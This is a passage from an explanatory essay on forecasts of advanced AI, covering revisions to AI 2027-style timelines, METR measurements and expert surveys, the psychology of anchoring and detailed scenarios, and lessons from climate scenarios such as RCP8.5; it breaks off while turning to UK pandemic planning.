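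The probability depends on whether the inputs are correlated. If growth is always fast when the gap is small and slow when it is large, the possible waits are 1, 4 and 16 years, and the chance of the one-year case rises to 33 percent. If growth is always slow when the gap is small and fast when it is large, the wait is always four years and the extreme scenario disappears. The median is four years in all three versions. A modeller's assumption about how inputs are related can therefore affect the extreme scenario more than the headline date, though readers seldom hear about it.

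*AI 2027* has a similar place in its authors' range of expectations. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. That probability is a reasonable basis for a contingency plan, but it is much lower than most readers would infer from a story with dates in it.

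### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. At that time, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion was 2028. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

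That change came partly from new data and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 percent reliability, but he lowered the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂3 × 4 ≈ 6.3).

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. With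 such a system, a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

The December model had given later dates largely because the team expected less speed-up from partly automated research. If METR is right, this revision was in the wrong direction. But the new forecast depends heavily on METR's partly redacted investigation of one company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the same evidence very seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

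### What happened compared with what people forecast

Experts' forecasts of AI test results have been too low in 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey of its expert panel on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the growth expected by December had happened within three weeks.

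The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success until 2030. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes 1.4 doublings, or about ten months at METR's slow rate of one doubling every seven months, if that rate also applies to 80 percent success. The experts' forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was closer to the trend but still later than this calculation suggests.

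Forecasters also expected less acceleration in AI research than METR found. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an earlier pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, a threefold speed-up. METR's estimate of about two is below that threshold, but its range extends to three, so the superforecasters' 8 percent now looks low.

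The record of *AI 2027* is more mixed. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's early predictions, it found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 30 months from April 2025 to the story's turning point in October 2027 would become 46 months, ending in early 2029. Benchmark scores and data centre construction did much to raise the average, and company revenue reached about 80 percent of the prediction and later exceeded it. But the speed-up that AI gave to research, the measure the plot depends on most, was only 17 percent of the predicted amount.

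By November the team thought the speed-up was ahead of the story. Some of this change is probably real, but some may come from how it was measured, because METR inferred the new figure mainly from the scores of Anthropic's models. Naam credits forecasters with some strikingly accurate predictions but doubts that such scores reflect ordinary work, citing internal data from Google and OpenAI.

Predictions of rapid change outside the laboratory have done worse. Amodei gave a range of one to five years for mass unemployment, and the first year passed without a rise in unemployment. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so AI would have to improve a great deal within months for that prediction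 to come true.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls an overthrow by May an outlier prediction, and reports that most people who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely a few years away. Christiano gave no number, so if neither event happens by May, that would not show he was wrong.

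### What remains unvalidated

Sarma and colleagues reviewed these methods for RAND in early 2026 and found that nobody can yet say how reliable any of them is for AGI. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has come true. A study of 95 older predictions about AI found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed. It also found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The 2042 date in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18 years ahead when researchers gave it, so this pattern may be continuing.

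Skill at short-term questions might not help either. Superforecasters and AI experts who argued for months about the risks of AI still disagreed substantially at the end. A single team or person usually builds each simulation model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce Cotra's or Davidson's results. Small changes to some inputs move Cotra's date by decades. Davidson's result depends mostly on how fast AI can take over research tasks, which is what a user would want to learn from the model.

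The review, which language models mostly drafted, also needs checking. In one place it defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is far easier. It also attributes the late date for full automation partly to the time needed for deployment, although the survey asked only what machines could do. These errors affect the comparison behind the wording effect, but they don't undermine the review's criticism of the models.

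The methods that show a shift towards earlier dates are not fully independent. The AI Futures model uses METR's data, Metaculus users can read both, and Cotra now works at METR. If METR's tests overstate progress, several forecasts will be wrong together. These links weaken Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift is more convincing because it appears across independent methods.

### Why the dates are decades apart

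Surveys, Metaculus and simulation models all give earlier dates than they did in 2020, even after the reversals. They also agree that large advances by 2030 are likely. The economists who forecast almost ordinary growth still gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI. Most of the differences in the dates come from what each group had to forecast:

| Who forecast | When | Event | Central date |
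|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's conditions | about 2033 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if ever by 2100 |
| AI experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if ever by 2100 |
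| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters and AI experts for broadly similar events fall within eight years of one another, but one group of researchers' forecasts shifted by 56 years when the wording changed. The spread therefore depends much more on how the event is defined than on which experts are asked.

The AI Futures Project's date is early partly because the event it forecasts is narrow and partly because the team expects AI to speed up its own development. Someone who accepts the same data but expects the difficulty of research to cancel most of that speed-up can arrive at a date decades later. When people were asked also matters, since the AI researchers answered almost two years before METR's report on Anthropic.

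Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could replace the researchers at an AI company in 2027 and still be unable to do every human occupation until 2098. But anyone who expects an intelligence explosion would find a 71-year gap very hard to explain. Their disagreement with the 2098 forecast is about how the world works, not about the definition of AGI.

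## Do extreme scenarios distort judgement?

Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. His worry is partly about psychology, because an extreme scenario can change what readers expect even if its author states in the first line that it is not a prediction. Psychologists have separately studied how the number in a scenario, its images, its amount of detail and the way it divides up the future can affect judgement. They have also found that people tend to be too sure of their own expectations, so an extreme scenario can correct a reader's judgement as well as distort it.

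### The wheel of fortune

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw beforehand, even when that number carries no information. In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10, and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

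Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given and stop adjusting too early. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed that comparing a quantity with the number brings to mind facts that fit the number. They asked 32 German students whether a dimension of a famous building, such as the height of the Brandenburg Gate, was above or below a given number, which was either high or low. Some students then estimated the same dimension, and others estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. Estimates after high and low numbers differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension was the same, but by only 0.24 when it was different. (The standard deviation measures how much answers vary.) If the number alone caused the effect, the two gaps should have been similar.

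Chapman and Johnson (1994), in *The limits of anchoring*, found something similar in experiments on preferences, though with only eight students in each condition. Anchoring occurred only if the anchor and the answer were on the same scale. Hearing that unemployment could reach 20 percent should therefore affect someone's estimate of unemployment much more than their estimate of economic growth.

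The general anchoring effect has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high and low anchors move estimates about 0.8 standard deviations apart on average. If answers follow a bell curve, someone shown the high anchor will give a higher estimate than someone shown the low one about 72 percent of the time. The effect remained large after a correction for journals' preference for publishing positive results. But the results varied enormously, almost none of it due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. *Anchoring in economics*, which combined 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

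Merely seeing a number may not affect people's estimates. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* rejects some psychologists' claim that even an unrelated number in the background shifts estimates, and the large meta-analysis also found that such numbers have little or no effect. Scrolling past a headline about 20 percent unemployment is therefore different from hearing an interviewer ask, "Do you think unemployment will really reach 20 percent?" The interviewer's question has the same form as the one about African countries.

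Learning can also look like anchoring. Dario Amodei knows a lot about AI, so someone who moves their estimate towards his may be responding sensibly to evidence, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune provides no evidence about the United Nations. Anchoring would explain only the part of the shift that the evidence does not justify, and that part is hard to measure when people disagree about how much evidence his opinion provides.

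### Does an absurd number pull harder?

An absurdly high number can move estimates as much as a plausible one, but not in proportion to its size. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 67 students and eight questions. One question was about Gandhi's age at death, which was 78. Its plausible anchors were 64 and 79, and its implausible ones were 9 and 140. The other questions had similarly absurd anchors, such as 45,000 kilometres for the length of the river Elbe.

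Plausible high and low anchors moved the answers 0.17 standard deviations apart, and absurd ones moved them 0.42 apart. The difference between these gaps narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment supports only the claim that absurd anchors moved answers at least as far as plausible ones.

Chapman and Johnson asked people to value lotteries and found that implausibly extreme anchors had a proportionally smaller effect than anchors close to a lottery's expected value. This is compatible with Strack and Mussweiler's result, though it looks like the opposite. Strack and Mussweiler's absurd anchors were mostly more than ten times as far from the typical answer as the plausible ones, but the resulting gap was only about two and a half times as large, so each extra step away from the typical answer added much less.

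Duane Wegener and colleagues (2001) found in experiments that extreme anchors could move estimates less than moderate ones, even in absolute terms. They compared this to persuasion, where an outrageous claim prompts the audience to think of objections. The evidence conflicts on whether this happens reliably, but none of these experiments supports the idea that a bigger number always has a bigger effect. If Amodei had warned of 60 percent unemployment instead of 10 to 20 percent, he might have moved people's estimates only slightly further, or not as far.

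Printing a sensible figure beside an absurd one might not cancel the absurd figure's effect on judgement. In experiments on salary offers, an implausibly high number raised offers even when participants also had a relevant figure to work from.

The range of available answers also affects judgement. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, found that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. They were less likely to move beyond a given distance from an anchor when that distance was close to the largest move allowed. This suggests that the range of a set of scenarios could distort how people judge each one. Unemployment of 10 percent probably feels extreme in a set that stops at 12 percent and moderate in a set that goes up to 40, although the evidence for it is the same.

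### Imagining an event

A scenario can also make an event seem more likely even when it contains no numbers. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. His paper *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that the first group then thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. He found a similar effect with a college football team's season.

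Tversky and Kahneman attributed effects like this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember and imagine than rare ones. But they noted that a vivid list of what could go wrong can make an expedition seem extremely dangerous, even if the disasters are unlikely. People can also badly underestimate a danger that is hard to picture.

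Struggling to imagine something can even make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined catching a version with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to get it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Citrini's memo illustrates a crash with dated headlines and a product manager driving for Uber, which makes it much easier to picture than a slow decline in labour's share of income. By this logic, readers would overestimate the risk of such a crash compared with the risk of a slow decline.

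However, imagining a very frightening event may not make it seem more likely. In several experiments, Scott Plous (1989) asked people to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Giving them a high or low number first moved their estimates, and *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, cites this as evidence that anchoring affects even judgements about the apocalypse. But asking people to imagine a nuclear war in vivid detail made no significant difference. Some people may avoid thinking about a disaster or refuse to believe in it, which would offset the effect of picturing it clearly. A scenario in which AI kills almost everyone resembles nuclear war more than it resembles a Carter victory, so imagining it might change expectations less than critics fear.

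### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because whenever the detailed version is true, the simpler version is true too. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Even professional forecasters can judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, over three times as high,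 even though this scenario required both events to happen. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to believe.

Causal stories about AI invite the same error. Suppose that a scenario has five steps: AI can do most office work, companies adopt it quickly, they dismiss staff instead of expanding, displaced workers cut their spending, and the government responds too late. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the previous steps have happened, the chance of the whole chain is:

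0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

A reader who finds every step believable can easily conclude that the story will probably happen, though it has about a one-in-six chance.

Critics of AI scenarios sometimes use this kind of multiplication to make any detailed story look improbable, which can also be misleading. It matters whether each 70 percent takes the earlier steps into account. If it does, the answer is 17 percent. If 70 percent is the chance of each step taken separately, the answer depends on how the steps are related. Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Each step has a 95 percent chance if it advances quickly and a 45 percent chance if it advances slowly. The chance of each step is still 70 percent overall, but the chance of all five is now:

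(0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.40

In the most extreme case, where either all five steps happen or none do, the chance is 70 percent.

There may also be other routes to the same outcome. If two more chains, each independent of the others and each with a 17 percent chance, also lead to mass unemployment, the chance that at least one of the three does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.168)³ ≈ 0.42

In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment reaches double digits without the fall in spending or the financial crisis in Citrini's story. Showing that Citrini's chain of events is improbable therefore does not show that double-digit unemployment is improbable.

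People are bad at both parts of this problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) reported an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from bags:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red | 48% |
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red | 52% |

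Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, choosing the less likely event each time. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people tend to overestimate the chance that a chain of events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. Readers of an AI scenario could therefore believe too strongly in its plot and still worry too little about serious disruption in general. Showing them that the plot is unlikely would correct only the first mistake.

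### Too many branches

Writing several scenarios instead of one avoids fixing attention on a single plot, but people tend to give a possibility more total probability when they see it divided into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent. Each named part reminds people of deaths they would otherwise have overlooked.

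Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing political experts' forecasts, found the same with scenarios. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. As they worked through more detailed branches, they found reasons to believe in each one, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than those committed to one big theory, were more easily misled because they could see how almost anything might happen.

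Suppose an official reads the British government's five AI scenarios and gives each a 30 percent chance. The total is 150 percent, so at least some of the estimates must be too high. Dividing each one by 1.5 brings the total to 100 percent, but this does not remove the bias if the writers split one kind of future into more scenarios than another. If four of the five scenarios end in disaster, an official who rates them all equally will give disaster an 80 percent chance merely because the writers thought of four versions of it. It helps to estimate the overall chance of disaster first, then divide it among the versions.

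### How scenarios can improve judgement

People who ignore extreme scenarios and use ordinary forecasts also start from an anchor, their own best guess, so these experiments don't clearly favour that approach. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. In most studies, the true value was outside the range about 30 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent. Experts were overconfident too, and rewards for accuracy did not solve the problem.

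Tversky and Kahneman also tested a remedy that resembles presenting an extreme scenario. They asked one group to name extreme values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, with only a 10 percent chance that the truth was more extreme. The truth was more extreme 24 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman then gave a second group the first group's median values and asked for the odds that the truth lay beyond them. The second group's average estimate was 34 percent, and the truth lay beyond those values 26 percent of the time. The second group therefore overestimated the odds by 8 points, a smaller error than the first group's 14-point underestimate.

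Both groups considered the same quantities, but the second started from an extreme value instead of its own best guess. Asking "What is the chance that unemployment exceeds 12 percent?" might therefore produce a better estimate than asking "What is the highest unemployment you can reasonably expect?" However, the experiment used facts that people could look up, so it doesn't show that the same holds for future technology.

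In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He argued that scenarios use one bias to reduce another. Detailed stories make unlikely futures seem more likely than they are, which helps people who would otherwise ignore them. This defence works only if the two errors are roughly the same size. A wider range is an improvement only if the truth falls outside it about as often as the person giving it expects.

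In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that management students who used scenario planning were less susceptible to the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. The students carried out an exercise, which is very different from reading a frightening essay. The evidence that scenarios reduce bias comes largely from people who build or work through several of them, while the public usually encounters only the most dramatic one.

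Sarma and colleagues at RAND worry more about the bias of people who plan only for what they expect. They advise decision-makers not to anchor on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", because preparing for a difficult future often yields tools that are also useful in an easier one. The experts whose spring 2026 forecasts of AI's time horizon were too low would probably have made better estimates if they had considered a more extreme scenario.

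### Experiments with messages about AI

A few experiments have tested messages about AI directly, and suggest that these change beliefs more easily than policy preferences. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

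Zhang and Anil Menon later tested the effect of dates by telling Americans that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The early dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely affected their support for retraining or a universal basic income. If extreme dates strongly distorted the public's judgement about policy, this experiment should have shown it. However, the participants read only a short passage and may have disbelieved the earliest date.

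Another concern is that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophic risks made readers more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate ones such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the immediate risks than about the catastrophic ones.

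None of these three projects had people read a long story with dated events, such as *AI 2027*, and then estimate how likely those events were. The Threshold 2030 conference came closer. Its participants wrote accounts of mass unemployment but still forecast only a small rise in unemployment. However, they were specialists who had also considered milder cases. The conference also had no comparison group, so their forecasts might have been even lower without the exercise.

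The general findings therefore apply only tentatively to AI scenarios. The anchoring results probably carry over best to surveys and interviews, where respondents are asked about a specific number and know little about the answer. Implausible numbers have less effect on people who are confident of their own estimate, but few people have good reason to be confident about AI in 2030. The conjunction fallacy should also carry over, since the Istanbul forecasters were judging real political events in their own field. The effect of vivid images is harder to predict because of Plous's result on nuclear war.

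A distorted estimate does not always distort the decision. In an experiment with 191 doctors in Iowa, an irrelevant number moved the doctors' estimates of the chance that a patient had a blood clot in the lung from 23 to 53 percent, but they chose much the same treatments. Doctors had established ways to treat such patients, whereas governments have no standard response to AI-driven unemployment, so a policymaker's estimate might affect the decision more than a doctor's does.

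### Forecasts that change the future

Public forecasts can affect events as well as judgements. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was growing at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry built its technology plans around this trend. Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the trend.

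Forecasts of AI could work in the same way. A prediction of powerful AI by 2027 attracts money and talented people to the companies trying to build it, which makes an early date more likely. Rival companies and governments may also hurry because they expect one another to hurry. But a shared date could help safety researchers and regulators prepare in time. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of slow progress may discourage investment or make officials complacent. Choosing a cautious date therefore does not prevent a forecaster from influencing events.

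A scenario can also cause some of the harm it describes. Citrini's essay, for example, may have lowered the share prices of companies it named. A company whose share price falls may have to cut costs, possibly including jobs. Similarly, if students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, employers might find too few recruits and automate the work sooner.

People often warn of a disaster in order to prevent it. If a government acts on the warning and the disaster does not happen, the warning has succeeded but will look wrong. To make such a claim testable, a forecaster can give two probabilities, such as a 20 percent chance of double-digit unemployment if the government does nothing and 8 percent if it adopts certain measures. Observers can then check whether the government adopted them. A forecaster who mentions a possible response only after the disaster fails to occur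 can excuse any failed prediction.

### The cost of false alarms

Repeated warnings that do not come true may lead people to ignore later ones. Some of the best evidence comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three quarters of them have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths.

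One or two false alarms may do little damage, however. In 1996 officials ordered evacuations on the South Carolina coast for two hurricanes that instead came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a survey of residents, found that the first false alarm had played little part in their decisions about whether to leave the second time. People could see that the storms were real and had narrowly missed them. A false alarm about AI is different, because the public may not be able to tell whether a disaster nearly happened or was never likely.

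Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose that one forecaster gives mass unemployment a 20 percent chance each year and another gives it 2 percent, and that the public initially finds them equally credible. After three years without mass unemployment:

Chance of this if the first forecaster is right: 0.8³ ≈ 0.51  
Chance of this if the second is right: 0.98³ ≈ 0.94  
Credibility of the first: 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.94) ≈ 35 percent

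After three quiet years, the first forecaster's credibility should fall from 50 to 35 percent. People who dismiss the warning completely are overreacting, and people who say the quiet years are no evidence against it are also wrong.

The public cannot do this calculation for someone who says only that something "could" happen, and may stop trusting others as well. If AI companies keep saying that mass unemployment is near and it does not happen, officials may also discount a later warning from statisticians who see it starting in the payroll data.

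## What happened when other fields planned around extremes?

Climate scientists, emergency planners and bank supervisors have worked with extreme scenarios for many years, and their experience shows that these scenarios can fail in several ways besides raising false alarms.

### The worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate modellers have to decide how much greenhouse gas to put into their simulations. In 2011 researchers gave them four standard pathways, so that groups using different models could compare results. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress with no climate policy. By 2100, coal use grows fivefold and annual carbon dioxide emissions triple.

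Many scenarios without climate policy had much lower emissions than RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it was at about the 90th percentile of those available, and that some of the others were as low as RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. But many papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were what would happen if nobody acted. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) found in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that RCP8.5 and its near-identical successor, SSP5-8.5, made up about half of the scenario mentions in the last two reports on climate impacts from the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research.

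Hausfather and colleagues blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop the pathways, says RCP8.5 was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk case. But the scenario's developers supplied the label that others misused. The blogger Kummer (2015) found that their original paper calls RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case". The sentence goes on to specify low income, high population and high energy demand, but a hurried reader would remember the first half.

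Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because this distorts estimates of what policy achieves. The average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and current policies lead to about 2.8°C, so policy and cheaper clean energy have probably prevented around 0.7°C. Measuring from RCP8.5, the worst case, gives 1.7°C, more than twice as much. A government that assumed an extreme AI scenario would happen without intervention would likewise overestimate the benefits of intervening.

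RCP8.5 also had defenders. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) found that the scenario matched total emissions up to then within 1 percent, and argued that it was the best fit until the middle of the century. The match is weak evidence, because the pathways differ little in their early years. Annual emissions have since flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5. Korinek and colleagues' three economic scenarios for AI are just as hard to tell apart in their early years.

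### Too much catastrophe or too little?

Two years after Hausfather and Peters's criticism, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers were neglecting the worst cases. Some methods of choosing under uncertainty require them. The minimax rule, for example, ranks policies by their worst outcomes. Extreme warming is also not very unlikely. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, but there is an 18 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. Kemp and colleagues suggested that studying such cases could help governments prepare emergency measures, such as a treaty with stronger commitments that take effect at early signs of abrupt change. They also noted that research on "nuclear winter" in the 1980s had strengthened the case for disarmament.

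Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but thought that research already focused too much on implausible ones and too little on more likely futures. They warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies. Mistaken predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

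In *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the original team objected that counting mentions of RCP8.5 measures the wrong thing. The pathway specifies only what people emit. A catastrophe could also come from a climate that reacts more strongly than expected, severe impacts, fragile societies or a bad response. Suppose that each of these five factors, including emissions, has a 99 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and that they are independent:

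0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

That leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. The 99 percent figure is only an illustration, and Kemp and colleagues don't think the factors are independent. They also cited evidence from text searches that warming of 3°C or more is studied less than its likelihood justifies.

Both counts can be right. Climate researchers had run many simulations with extreme emissions but had done little work on extreme outcomes, such as how societies might break down. Burgess and colleagues had the better case on emissions. Even Kemp and colleagues conceded that levels like those in RCP8.5 now looked unlikely, but their argument for studying catastrophe does not depend on such high emissions. Similarly, showing that AI is unlikely to automate its own development by 2027 does not show that weaker AI is safe.

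### Lowering the ceiling

Climate modellers have now abandoned the old high end. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the team that designs the standard scenarios judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, put the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

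| Highest scenario | Published | Warming in 2100 | 5–95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The new High scenario has about half the total emissions of SSP5-8.5 for the rest of the century. Its designers wanted emissions "as high as plausible", so they assumed that governments would roll back existing policies and that renewable energy would grow more slowly. The result is close to an average scenario without climate policy from ten years ago, so what counts as extreme has changed over time.

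The designers also renamed the scenarios after their emissions, from Very Low to High, and dropped the fictional world without any climate policy that people had called "business as usual". The Medium scenario keeps the policies of 2025, but the designers warn that it is not a "most likely" case. They assign no probabilities, because researchers do not agree on a method for estimating them. Van Vuuren and colleagues say only that they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. This gives planners some help, but a town deciding how high to build a sea wall still has to guess how much less likely the extremes are.

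A lower top scenario does not rule out very high warming. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the consortium of modelling teams, notes that warming could still pass 4°C by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Earlier studies of a hotter world also remain useful, because they show what would happen at a given temperature, regardless of how the world reached it. Similarly, a study of how unemployment insurance would cope with 12 percent unemployment would remain useful if AI displaced fewer people than the study assumed and a recession caused the other job losses.

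Years of carelessly calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" gave opponents of climate policy a valid point to build on when the scenario was retired. In May 2026 President Trump claimed that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues pointed out that the IPCC does not write the scenarios and that RCP8.5 was never a prediction. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Hausfather, a climate scientist, as calling the complaint about "business as usual" "a reasonable criticism".

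Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Climate modellers replace their scenarios every six or seven years, which is slow even for climate work. The previous set used data up to 2015, so several of the years it projected had passed before the IPCC used it in 2021. AI scenarios six or seven years old would predate ChatGPT. AI forecasts may also err in the opposite direction. Emissions were lower than the extreme scenario projected, whereas in 2026 AI systems did better on tests than most experts had forecast. The climate case therefore supports labelling scenarios clearly and revising them regularly, but it gives no reason to assume that the most extreme AI scenarios are too extreme.

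### The wrong pandemic

British emergency planners labelled their extreme scenario correctly but still prepared badly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) reports that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" so that hospitals, councils and other services would know the scale of emergency to prepare for. The 2019 version included up to 820,000 deaths.

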